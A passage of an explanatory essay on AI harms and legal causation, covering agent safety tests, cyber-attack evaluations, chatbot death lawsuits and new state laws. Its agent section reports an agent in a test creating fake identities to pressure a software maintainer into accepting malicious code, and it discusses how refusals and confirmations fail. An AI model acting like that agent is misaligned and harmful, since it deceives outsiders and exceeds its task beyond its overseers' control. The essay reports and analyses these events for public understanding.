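Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused about equally often in conversation, but once given tools, Qwen3-14B was more than twice as likely to carry out a request it had refused. A developer who tested only the conversations would have missed this difference. Command R 7B has the lowest figure in the third column, but this is weak evidence of safety because it used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and each time it did, the action was unsafe.

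The versions with tools also told the model which tools to use, and this difference in wording may explain part of the gap. Gupta and colleagues also examined a pattern inside the models that other researchers have linked to refusal. It was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. Restoring it to its usual strength prevented some unsafe actions, mostly because the model stopped using tools altogether.

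Anyone can download all five models, and some are more than two years old, so these percentages are a poor guide to the leading products. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a blog post for developers, gives refusal rates for malicious tasks that involve operating a computer. Without additional safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 88% of them and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 78%. Those rates are much better, but Opus 4.6 still failed to refuse 12% of the tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did but also refuses more harmless ones, so agents evidently face the same trade-off as chatbots.

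A robot could injure someone directly, whereas an agent on a computer would have to act through a machine or a person. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a test that includes 150 pairs of household tasks in which objects are handled, each with one harmful and one harmless request. The pairing is useful because a model that refused everything, or was unable to complete any task, would look perfectly safe on the harmful tasks alone. But the test used small or inexpensive models, and household tasks are very different from a person trying to persuade a powerful robot to attack.

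### Ability and willingness

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network simulated by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. It then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and has no deliberately planted way in.

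Two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber test in every completed run, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) gives the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

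Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. Even a 78% success rate would be alarming at a cost of $168.

The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In a real company, somebody might notice an intruder during those 15 hours and shut it out.

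The institute also ran the models with their cyber safeguards off. It therefore measured what they are able to do, and not whether they would do it for a member of the public who asked. An agent causes harm on request only if it tries and succeeds:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries}).$$

Refusal training lowers the chance that the model attempts the act. The institute measured the other factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds. In OpenAI's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. If we count every reply that wasn't a refusal as an attempt, the chance of an attempt fell from 41% to 8.5%. But on a network like Zero Energy, the chance that an attempt succeeds rose from about 0 to nearly 1, so the chance that a request leads to a successful attack rose from about 0 to about 8.5%.

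These figures come from tests with different requests, so 8.5% is not an estimate of anyone's real chance of success. Repeated attempts would raise that chance, and classifiers and account bans would lower it. A model can refuse much more often than its predecessor and still be more dangerous, because it can do much more when it doesn't refuse.

### Harm that nobody asked for

Sometimes the person who gives the instruction hasn't chosen the harm either. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a security challenge that the institute gave to agents in July 2026. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access open and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test.

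The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used fake identities it had created to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, or not to, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the challenge had no permitted solution. The institute couldn't establish how far the agent was treating the people it contacted as part of a fictional exercise. It counted an unsanctioned action in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, but these weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts an earlier one had left behind.

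If the code had gone in and somebody had been harmed, it would have made little sense to say that a person had chosen that harm. The testers chose the task and the risky conditions, and the agent's output determined the rest. The agent's maker could have accused the testers of carelessness, but not of misusing its product to commit murder.

### What can still stop an agent

No court or official investigation appears to have traced a death to an agent that followed a harmful instruction. This is only mildly reassuring, because highly capable agents are new and such a death could be hard to trace. A similar problem arose in 2020, when ransomware disrupted a hospital in Düsseldorf and an ambulance had to take a patient to another city. She died, but German prosecutors could not establish that the delay had killed her.

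The simplest safeguard is to limit the agent's tools. Even a user with a convincing story can't get an agent to send money if it can only read bank statements. This makes tool limits more dependable than refusals. The drawback is that people want agents for sending money, running programs and placing orders.

Developers can also make an agent ask for permission before it uses a particular tool or takes a serious step. This restores a human decision that the agent would otherwise remove, and even a short pause might help someone in despair or a rage. Confirmation does not stop a determined attacker, because he is the one who confirms, as people did at every major step of the espionage campaign. An honest user who has approved 50 harmless steps may also approve the next one without reading it.

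Checks therefore work better against misuse when someone other than the user controls them, as with the maintainer who rejected the malicious code. A company could also adapt the rules from Gupta and colleagues' test to block unsafe actions before they happen. The rules wrongly flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model. But a rule that checks for an approval number will accept an invented one unless the software verifies it with the issuer.

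After the July incident, the AI Security Institute began to tighten limits on internet access and to add monitoring that can block an action during a test. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of risky requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A user who tells the model a false story should therefore get less help if the account is already flagged. These measures don't restrain a person who runs a downloaded model, because he decides which tools it has and whether it needs his approval to use them.

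## How courts decide whether words caused an act

In the lawsuits over deaths, a person carried out the final act, and courts had rules for such cases long before chatbots existed. Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused the harm.

### What a plaintiff has to prove about cause

Courts begin with the but-for test. In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the death probably wouldn't have happened without the defendant's conduct. This gets harder when the argument has several steps. Take the reply in which ChatGPT asked Adam Raine not to leave a sign of his plans in his room. It caused his death only if he would otherwise have left the sign, and his parents would have seen it and got him help in time. Suppose each of these three steps is 75% likely if the earlier ones are true (an invented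 figure). The chance that all three are true is

$$0.75^3 \approx 42\%.$$

A claim based on this reply alone would then fail, even though each step in it is probably true. The Raines can also rely on the rest of the conversations, which gives them more than one way to reach the same conclusion.

Statistics about chatbots in general won't help a family much unless the effect is very large. If chatbots multiply the risk of suicide in some group by $R$, and don't prevent any suicides in it, the share of the group's suicides that they caused is

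$$\frac{R-1}{R}.$$

With $R = 1.1$, chatbots would have caused about 9% of the suicides, or 100 out of 1,100. Each family would have only a 9% chance that their case was one of the 100, so none could win on the statistics alone. The share caused by chatbots passes 50% only when $R$ is more than 2. A US federal appeals court reasoned this way in 1995, when it rejected claims that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Families therefore need evidence about the individual, such as the chat logs.

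California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning it contributed in more than a remote or trivial way. The standard instruction usually adds that conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so using the term in their complaint doesn't exempt the Raines from the but-for test.

The result also depends on which alternative one compares with what happened. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) discusses what would have happened if the suspect hadn't got his information from ChatGPT, and on that comparison the chatbot probably made little difference. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, argues in her lawsuit that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that police might need to investigate, PBS reported. A call to the police might have saved her husband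 even if none of ChatGPT's answers helped the gunman. A court therefore has to decide what the company should have done before it can decide what difference that would have made.

Even a but-for cause can be too remote for liability. The gunman couldn't have typed his questions if his teachers hadn't taught him to read. Courts exclude causes like this partly by asking whether the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, even if not its details.

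In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a Los Angeles radio station over a death caused by two of its listeners. The station had offered money to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station had only broadcast words, and the teenagers had chosen to speed, but the court held the station liable because it should have foreseen that young listeners would race. The court also rejected a free speech defence.

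OpenAI has rules about self-harm, so it can't easily argue that suicide is an unforeseeable kind of harm. Whether it should have foreseen that a particular user would act is a separate question.

### When someone else's choice breaks the chain

A defendant can also argue that somebody's later act was a superseding cause. *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the Oxford legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, contains the best-known explanation of this idea. In one of their examples, a man drops a lit cigarette and starts a small fire. If a breeze spreads it, he has caused the larger fire. But if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, we say that the stranger caused the larger fire, although it wouldn't have happened without the cigarette.

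Hart and Honoré thought that ordinary people and judges trace causes back through natural events and accidents but usually stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act. They can trace causes further back if the person acted under threat, by mistake or while seriously disturbed. Hart and Honoré treated persuasion as a special case. Someone who acts on a reason given by another person still chooses to act, but the persuader may share responsibility.

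The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that we sometimes do speak of causing a voluntary act, especially one that was easy to predict. OpenAI can predict with near certainty that some of its hundreds of millions of users will try to hurt someone, but it can't easily predict which ones. Feinberg's objection therefore applies more strongly to how a company designs a model for everyone than to its failure to stop one user.

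Courts make an exception when the defendant was responsible for guarding against the later act. In the 1948 English case *Stansbie v Troman*, a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief stole her jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the decorator was liable because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out. The families can make the same argument about refusal training, which is meant to withhold help from people who mean harm. OpenAI can reply that a company doesn't take on a legal duty to every possible victim just by adding a safeguard.

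American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. The main exceptions are for defendants who had custody of the person, such as hospitals and jails, and for those whose wrongdoing produced a state of mind in which the person couldn't control himself.

A child's choice is less likely to break the chain of causation, because a child's judgement and self-control are still developing. This doesn't change suddenly at any age. Raine was 16 and understood that death is permanent, so in that sense he was informed. But he also wrote that he wanted someone to find the sign and stop him, which suggests he hadn't made a settled choice.

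A person in psychosis may act on a false belief. Stein-Erik Soelberg apparently believed that his mother was trying to poison him when he killed her, so on Hart and Honoré's account his act was not fully informed. That removes the defence that his own choice broke the causal chain, but it doesn't prove that ChatGPT's replies caused the killing. If his delusion would have led him to kill her without the replies, they fail the but-for test.

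The case of a sane adult whose friend urges him to kill himself is harder to classify. He knows the facts and nobody forces him. But if he was undecided and the friend kept pressing until he gave in, the friend seems to have done more than watch him choose. Much depends on whether he asked for encouragement to do what he had already decided to do, or was looking for a reason to stop.

Of these cases, that of Tristan Roberts, who asked DeepSeek to compare two weapons before he killed his mother, is the easiest for a chatbot's maker to defend. He was 18, had planned the murder for weeks and, according to the judge, could have controlled himself. The chatbot's answer gave him no reason to kill her. Unless DeepSeek's maker had a duty to protect people from users like him, his choice breaks the chain of causation, even if the answer affected which weapon he used.

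### A phone call, a murder manual and a mushroom guide

In 2014 Conrad Roy, 18, killed himself in Massachusetts. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, 17, had spent weeks urging him by text to do it. On the night he died, he broke off the attempt because he was afraid, and Carter told him over the phone to go on. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* in 2019.

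The trial judge reasoned that Roy had interrupted his own plan by stopping, and that Carter's instruction and her failure to call for help then led to his death. He didn't think the weeks of messages had caused it. The evidence about the phone call was thin because nobody had recorded it and the prosecution relied mainly on a text Carter later sent to a friend.

A chatbot, like Carter, can be present at that moment. It replies within seconds, the person has told it how they feel, and nobody else may know what is happening. Jonathan Gavalas repeatedly told Gemini that he was afraid, and his father alleges that its replies answered his objections to dying. Unlike Carter's phone call, the conversation left a transcript.

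The comparison fails on state of mind. The prosecution had to prove that Carter behaved recklessly towards someone she knew was in danger, but as far as is known nobody at Google was reading Gavalas's messages as he wrote them. A court cannot convict a model of manslaughter, so a prosecutor would have to show that people at the company behaved recklessly when they designed or released the product. Gemini also gave Gavalas a hotline number, whereas Carter called nobody.

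Other states might not have convicted Carter. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, had posed online as a suicidal young woman and encouraged strangers to kill themselves. In his case, the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's bans on encouraging or advising suicide in 2014 because they restricted too much protected speech. It upheld the ban on assisting suicide and said that words alone could count as assistance if they helped someone carry it out. Under that rule, a chatbot's practical answer would be easier to punish than its encouragement, although encouragement may sometimes do more to change a person's mind.

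*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* was about practical help with murder. In 1993 James Perry killed three people in Maryland for money, after buying a book of instructions for contract killers. The victims' relatives sued the publisher. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, didn't prevent a trial. The publisher settled in 1999, so no jury decided whether Perry would have committed the murders without the book.

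Perry's free choice didn't protect the publisher, because the relatives accused it of aiding and abetting him. A person who intentionally helps with a crime can share responsibility for it, even when someone else chose to commit it. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its legal argument, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI probably wouldn't concede the same about ChatGPT.

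A chatbot's answer may be more useful to a killer than that book was, but a company that trains its model to refuse murderers doesn't mean to help them. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use the same services as everyone else. A claim against a chatbot company is weaker still when the user gives a pretext, because even a human expert who believed Roberts was writing a book would not have meant to help him kill.

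*Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) concerned unintended harm. Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, arguing among other things that the book was a defective product. A federal appeals court rejected this argument because product liability law covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. The court also held that a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts.

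The court in *Winter* contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. It suggested that software might also be a product when it fails to do what its designers intended. A chatbot is software, but it produces text, so plaintiffs and defendants can both cite *Winter*.

A recent lawsuit comes close to the facts of *Winter*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They call this practising medicine without a licence. As far as the allegations show, she did not want to die, so OpenAI can't easily argue that she knowingly chose death. OpenAI is also not much like Putnam, which published a book written by other people, because OpenAI trained the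 model that allegedly generated the schedule, and the schedule was for one patient.

### What courts have decided about chatbots

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found that a chatbot caused a death. Judges have mostly decided whether lawsuits can continue and which court should hear them. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case at the start, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so a family that wins at this stage hasn't yet proved that the chatbot caused the death.

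The most important of these rulings came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed one of her claims and let the others proceed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

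Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". This avoids *Winter* for some claims, such as one about a missing age check, but not for a claim about a character's gloomy opinion, which would be an idea. Sycophancy is hard to classify because a designer's choice to make a model agreeable affects the user only through what the model writes.

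Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report republished by Middle Tennessee State University. But she ruled that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", so it might have won on this point later without showing that a program has a right to speak.

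Conway let the claims against Google continue partly because Google employees had allegedly raised concerns about the technology years earlier. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the court couldn't yet consider evidence about what Google later did to correct the problem. In January 2026, before Google had to present that evidence at trial, the companies agreed to settle this and similar cases, and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The agreement wasn't yet final when *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* described it.

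Clay Calvert, who thinks the First Amendment protects chatbot output, explains in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (2026) that this protection would probably defeat most claims, including those for negligence, unless the plaintiffs could meet the Supreme Court's test for incitement. That test covers speech that is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. An explanation of how to operate a shotgun doesn't urge anyone to fire it, even three minutes before a shooting. The test also fits suicide badly, because suicide isn't a crime in the United States.

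Joshi disagrees with Calvert. She has told the federal court hearing her case that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *Rice* gives her some support, because the appeals court allowed a claim over practical instructions without requiring proof of incitement. But the court relied on the assumption that the publisher intended to help murderers.

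### Section 230 and other kinds of harm

Websites in the United States usually have another defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects an online service from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a man posts a threat on a forum, his victim generally can't sue the forum for it. Whether an AI company has the same protection depends on who provided the chatbot's words.

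Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 doesn't apply "because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output". Sam Altman told senators in 2023 that he didn't think Section 230 was "even the right framework", and Conway didn't directly address it in *Garcia*, according to Semafor. A company could still argue that other people wrote the text used to train its model and that the user supplied the prompt. This argument is plausible when a chatbot copies a passage from a website, but much less plausible when it tells Soelberg that symbols on a receipt refer to his mother. No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 applies in a case involving a death.

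Judges have also begun to consider cases about chatbots' statements that don't involve a death. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a lawsuit over false accusations, including of sexual assault, that he says Google's Bard chatbot made about him. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Adams relied on ordinary defamation precedents for now. Cause is simpler in such a case because a false accusation can damage someone's reputation as soon as other people read and believe it, without anyone deciding to commit a crime.

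A verdict about social media may be more useful to the families. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google negligent and to blame for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The jury awarded her $6 million and held Meta responsible for 70%. So jurors can accept that a product harmed someone's mind and can divide responsibility between defendants, but this jury didn't have to decide whether a product had led someone to kill.

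### Where the lawsuits stand

Most of the death cases against OpenAI are in California. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated 12 of them and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). MLex calls all 12 wrongful death suits, but a few come from users who survived. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) officially titles them "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". Coordination keeps the courts from deciding the same legal questions repeatedly, but each family still has to prove what caused its own loss.

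The Raines' suit hasn't produced a verdict. If their claim that ChatGPT was a defective product reaches a jury, they will first have to prove that its design caused an injury. California law may then require OpenAI to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In that case, OpenAI would need evidence to justify how it balanced dangerous answers against false refusals.

The deaths of Soelberg and his mother, whom he killed, led to separate suits. The bank that administers his mother's estate sued in state court, and its case joined the coordinated group, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Emily Lyons and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. OpenAI argued that the federal case was too similar to the state one, but Judge Richard Seeborg let it continue in April 2026, writing that there was "doubt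 that resolution of the state court proceedings will resolve this matter", according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

There are good reasons to treat the two deaths separately. Soelberg's mother made no choice that could break the chain of causation, and as far as is known she never took part in the conversations. Soelberg took part in them and also killed someone, so a jury might well hold OpenAI partly responsible for her death but not for his.

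According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026), the Gavalas wrongful death and product liability case was at an early stage in April 2026, and Google had not yet filed an answer.

Two lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting are in federal court. Joshi sued in May 2026. In August, a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. The suspect has pleaded not guilty to murder, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's case, arguing in part that it had no duty to warn anyone. It has also asked to have the Tumbler Ridge suits in California dismissed. No judge appears to have ruled on whether an AI company has such a duty.

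The leading American case on the duty to warn is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a student at Berkeley killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a university psychologist that he intended to. California's supreme court ruled in 1976 that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

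OpenAI will say that it isn't anybody's therapist. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the same court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist, even though he had confided in them. That helps OpenAI, because most people would say that a pastor is closer to the people he counsels than a software company is to its users. The families' best answer in the Tumbler Ridge cases is that OpenAI did more than provide a chatbot, since its employees reviewed the shooter's account and debated calling the police. But *Tarasoff* concerned a victim whom the psychologist could have identified, and it's unclear whether the shooter had named anyone when the employees reviewed her account.

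One judge has acted before a threatened harm occurred. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Judge Kahn in San Francisco ordered the company to keep his account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day before she sued. An order like this requires a prediction of danger rather than proof of what caused a death, but someone has to know about the danger and get to court in time.

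### The investigations and suits by states

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in the university shooting. He doesn't appear to have charged OpenAI with a crime. Florida law treats a person who aids or counsels a crime as if he had committed it, so the gunman's free choice would not rule out a charge. But prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the helper intended the crime to happen. Nothing public suggests that anybody at OpenAI wanted a shooting or knew of the conversations beforehand. Unless investigators find something very surprising, a murder charge looks unlikely to succeed.

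Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's civil suit, filed in June, doesn't face that obstacle. It relies on consumer protection law and also names Altman, alleging that he "personally directed" ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release. In September a federal judge sent the suit back to a Florida state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The judge ruled on jurisdiction, not on whether the claims were sound.

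The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 filed separate complaints, although they share lawyers and long passages of text. Florida has also sued, so nine state courts may now consider much the same claims, as Bernard and Hendrix point out, and they could reach different conclusions. Iowa has added a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states can probably win without proving that OpenAI caused a death, because they mainly accuse it of making false promises about safety.

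### Cause without fault, and fault without cause

Proving that a chatbot caused a death does not prove that its maker did wrong, though people often argue as if it did. Suppose a company tests its model thoroughly, but a user believes that a harmless poem it wrote contains a hidden command to kill himself, and he does. The poem may be a but-for cause of his death, even though the company did nothing wrong.

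A company can also do wrong without causing a death. If OpenAI should have told the Canadian police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, it was wrong not to, whether or not the police would have stopped her. What the police would have done affects whether the families can win damages, but nobody at OpenAI knew this when they decided. If the decision were judged by its outcome, the company's blame would depend on the quality of a small town's police force.

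Legal liability doesn't always follow moral blame. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if it took every reasonable care. Courts accept this partly because the manufacturer can spread the cost among its customers. In most American states, a stranger who could easily save a drowning child has no legal duty to help. A court could likewise rule that OpenAI had no duty to call the police without deciding that it was right to stay silent.

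Blaming a company doesn't require excusing the killer. Roberts can deserve all the blame his judge gave him even if DeepSeek's maker was careless. Courts can divide damages by percentage because the total is fixed, but moral responsibility isn't a fixed amount that people have to divide.

### Laws that don't wait for proof of cause

Legislators have begun to regulate companies' behaviour directly, because a company can behave badly without anyone being able to prove that it caused a death. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Both apply to chatbots that can keep up something like a personal relationship with a user. Character.AI clearly fits that description. OpenAI could dispute whether ChatGPT does, though many people use it that way.

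In New York, the operator must make reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. It must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and has to show that the operator broke the rules but not that anyone died as a result.

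California requires operators to have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing suicide and self-harm content, and to publish details of the procedure. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Researchers will then have some public data, but they won't be able to tell from the number of referrals whether the referrals helped.

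California's SB 243 lets people injured as a result of a violation sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is more. They therefore have to prove that the violation caused their injury. A family would have to show, for instance, that a missing crisis referral made a difference. That is difficult to argue for someone like Raine, who received more than 100 referrals.

Another California law, AB 316, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute that the AI caused the harm or that the harm was foreseeable. The rule matters most for agents, whose makers might otherwise argue that no person made the decision that led to the harm.

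The suicide provisions in SB 243 and New York's law protect users from harming themselves. Neither law requires a company to call the police about a user who is planning to kill someone else.
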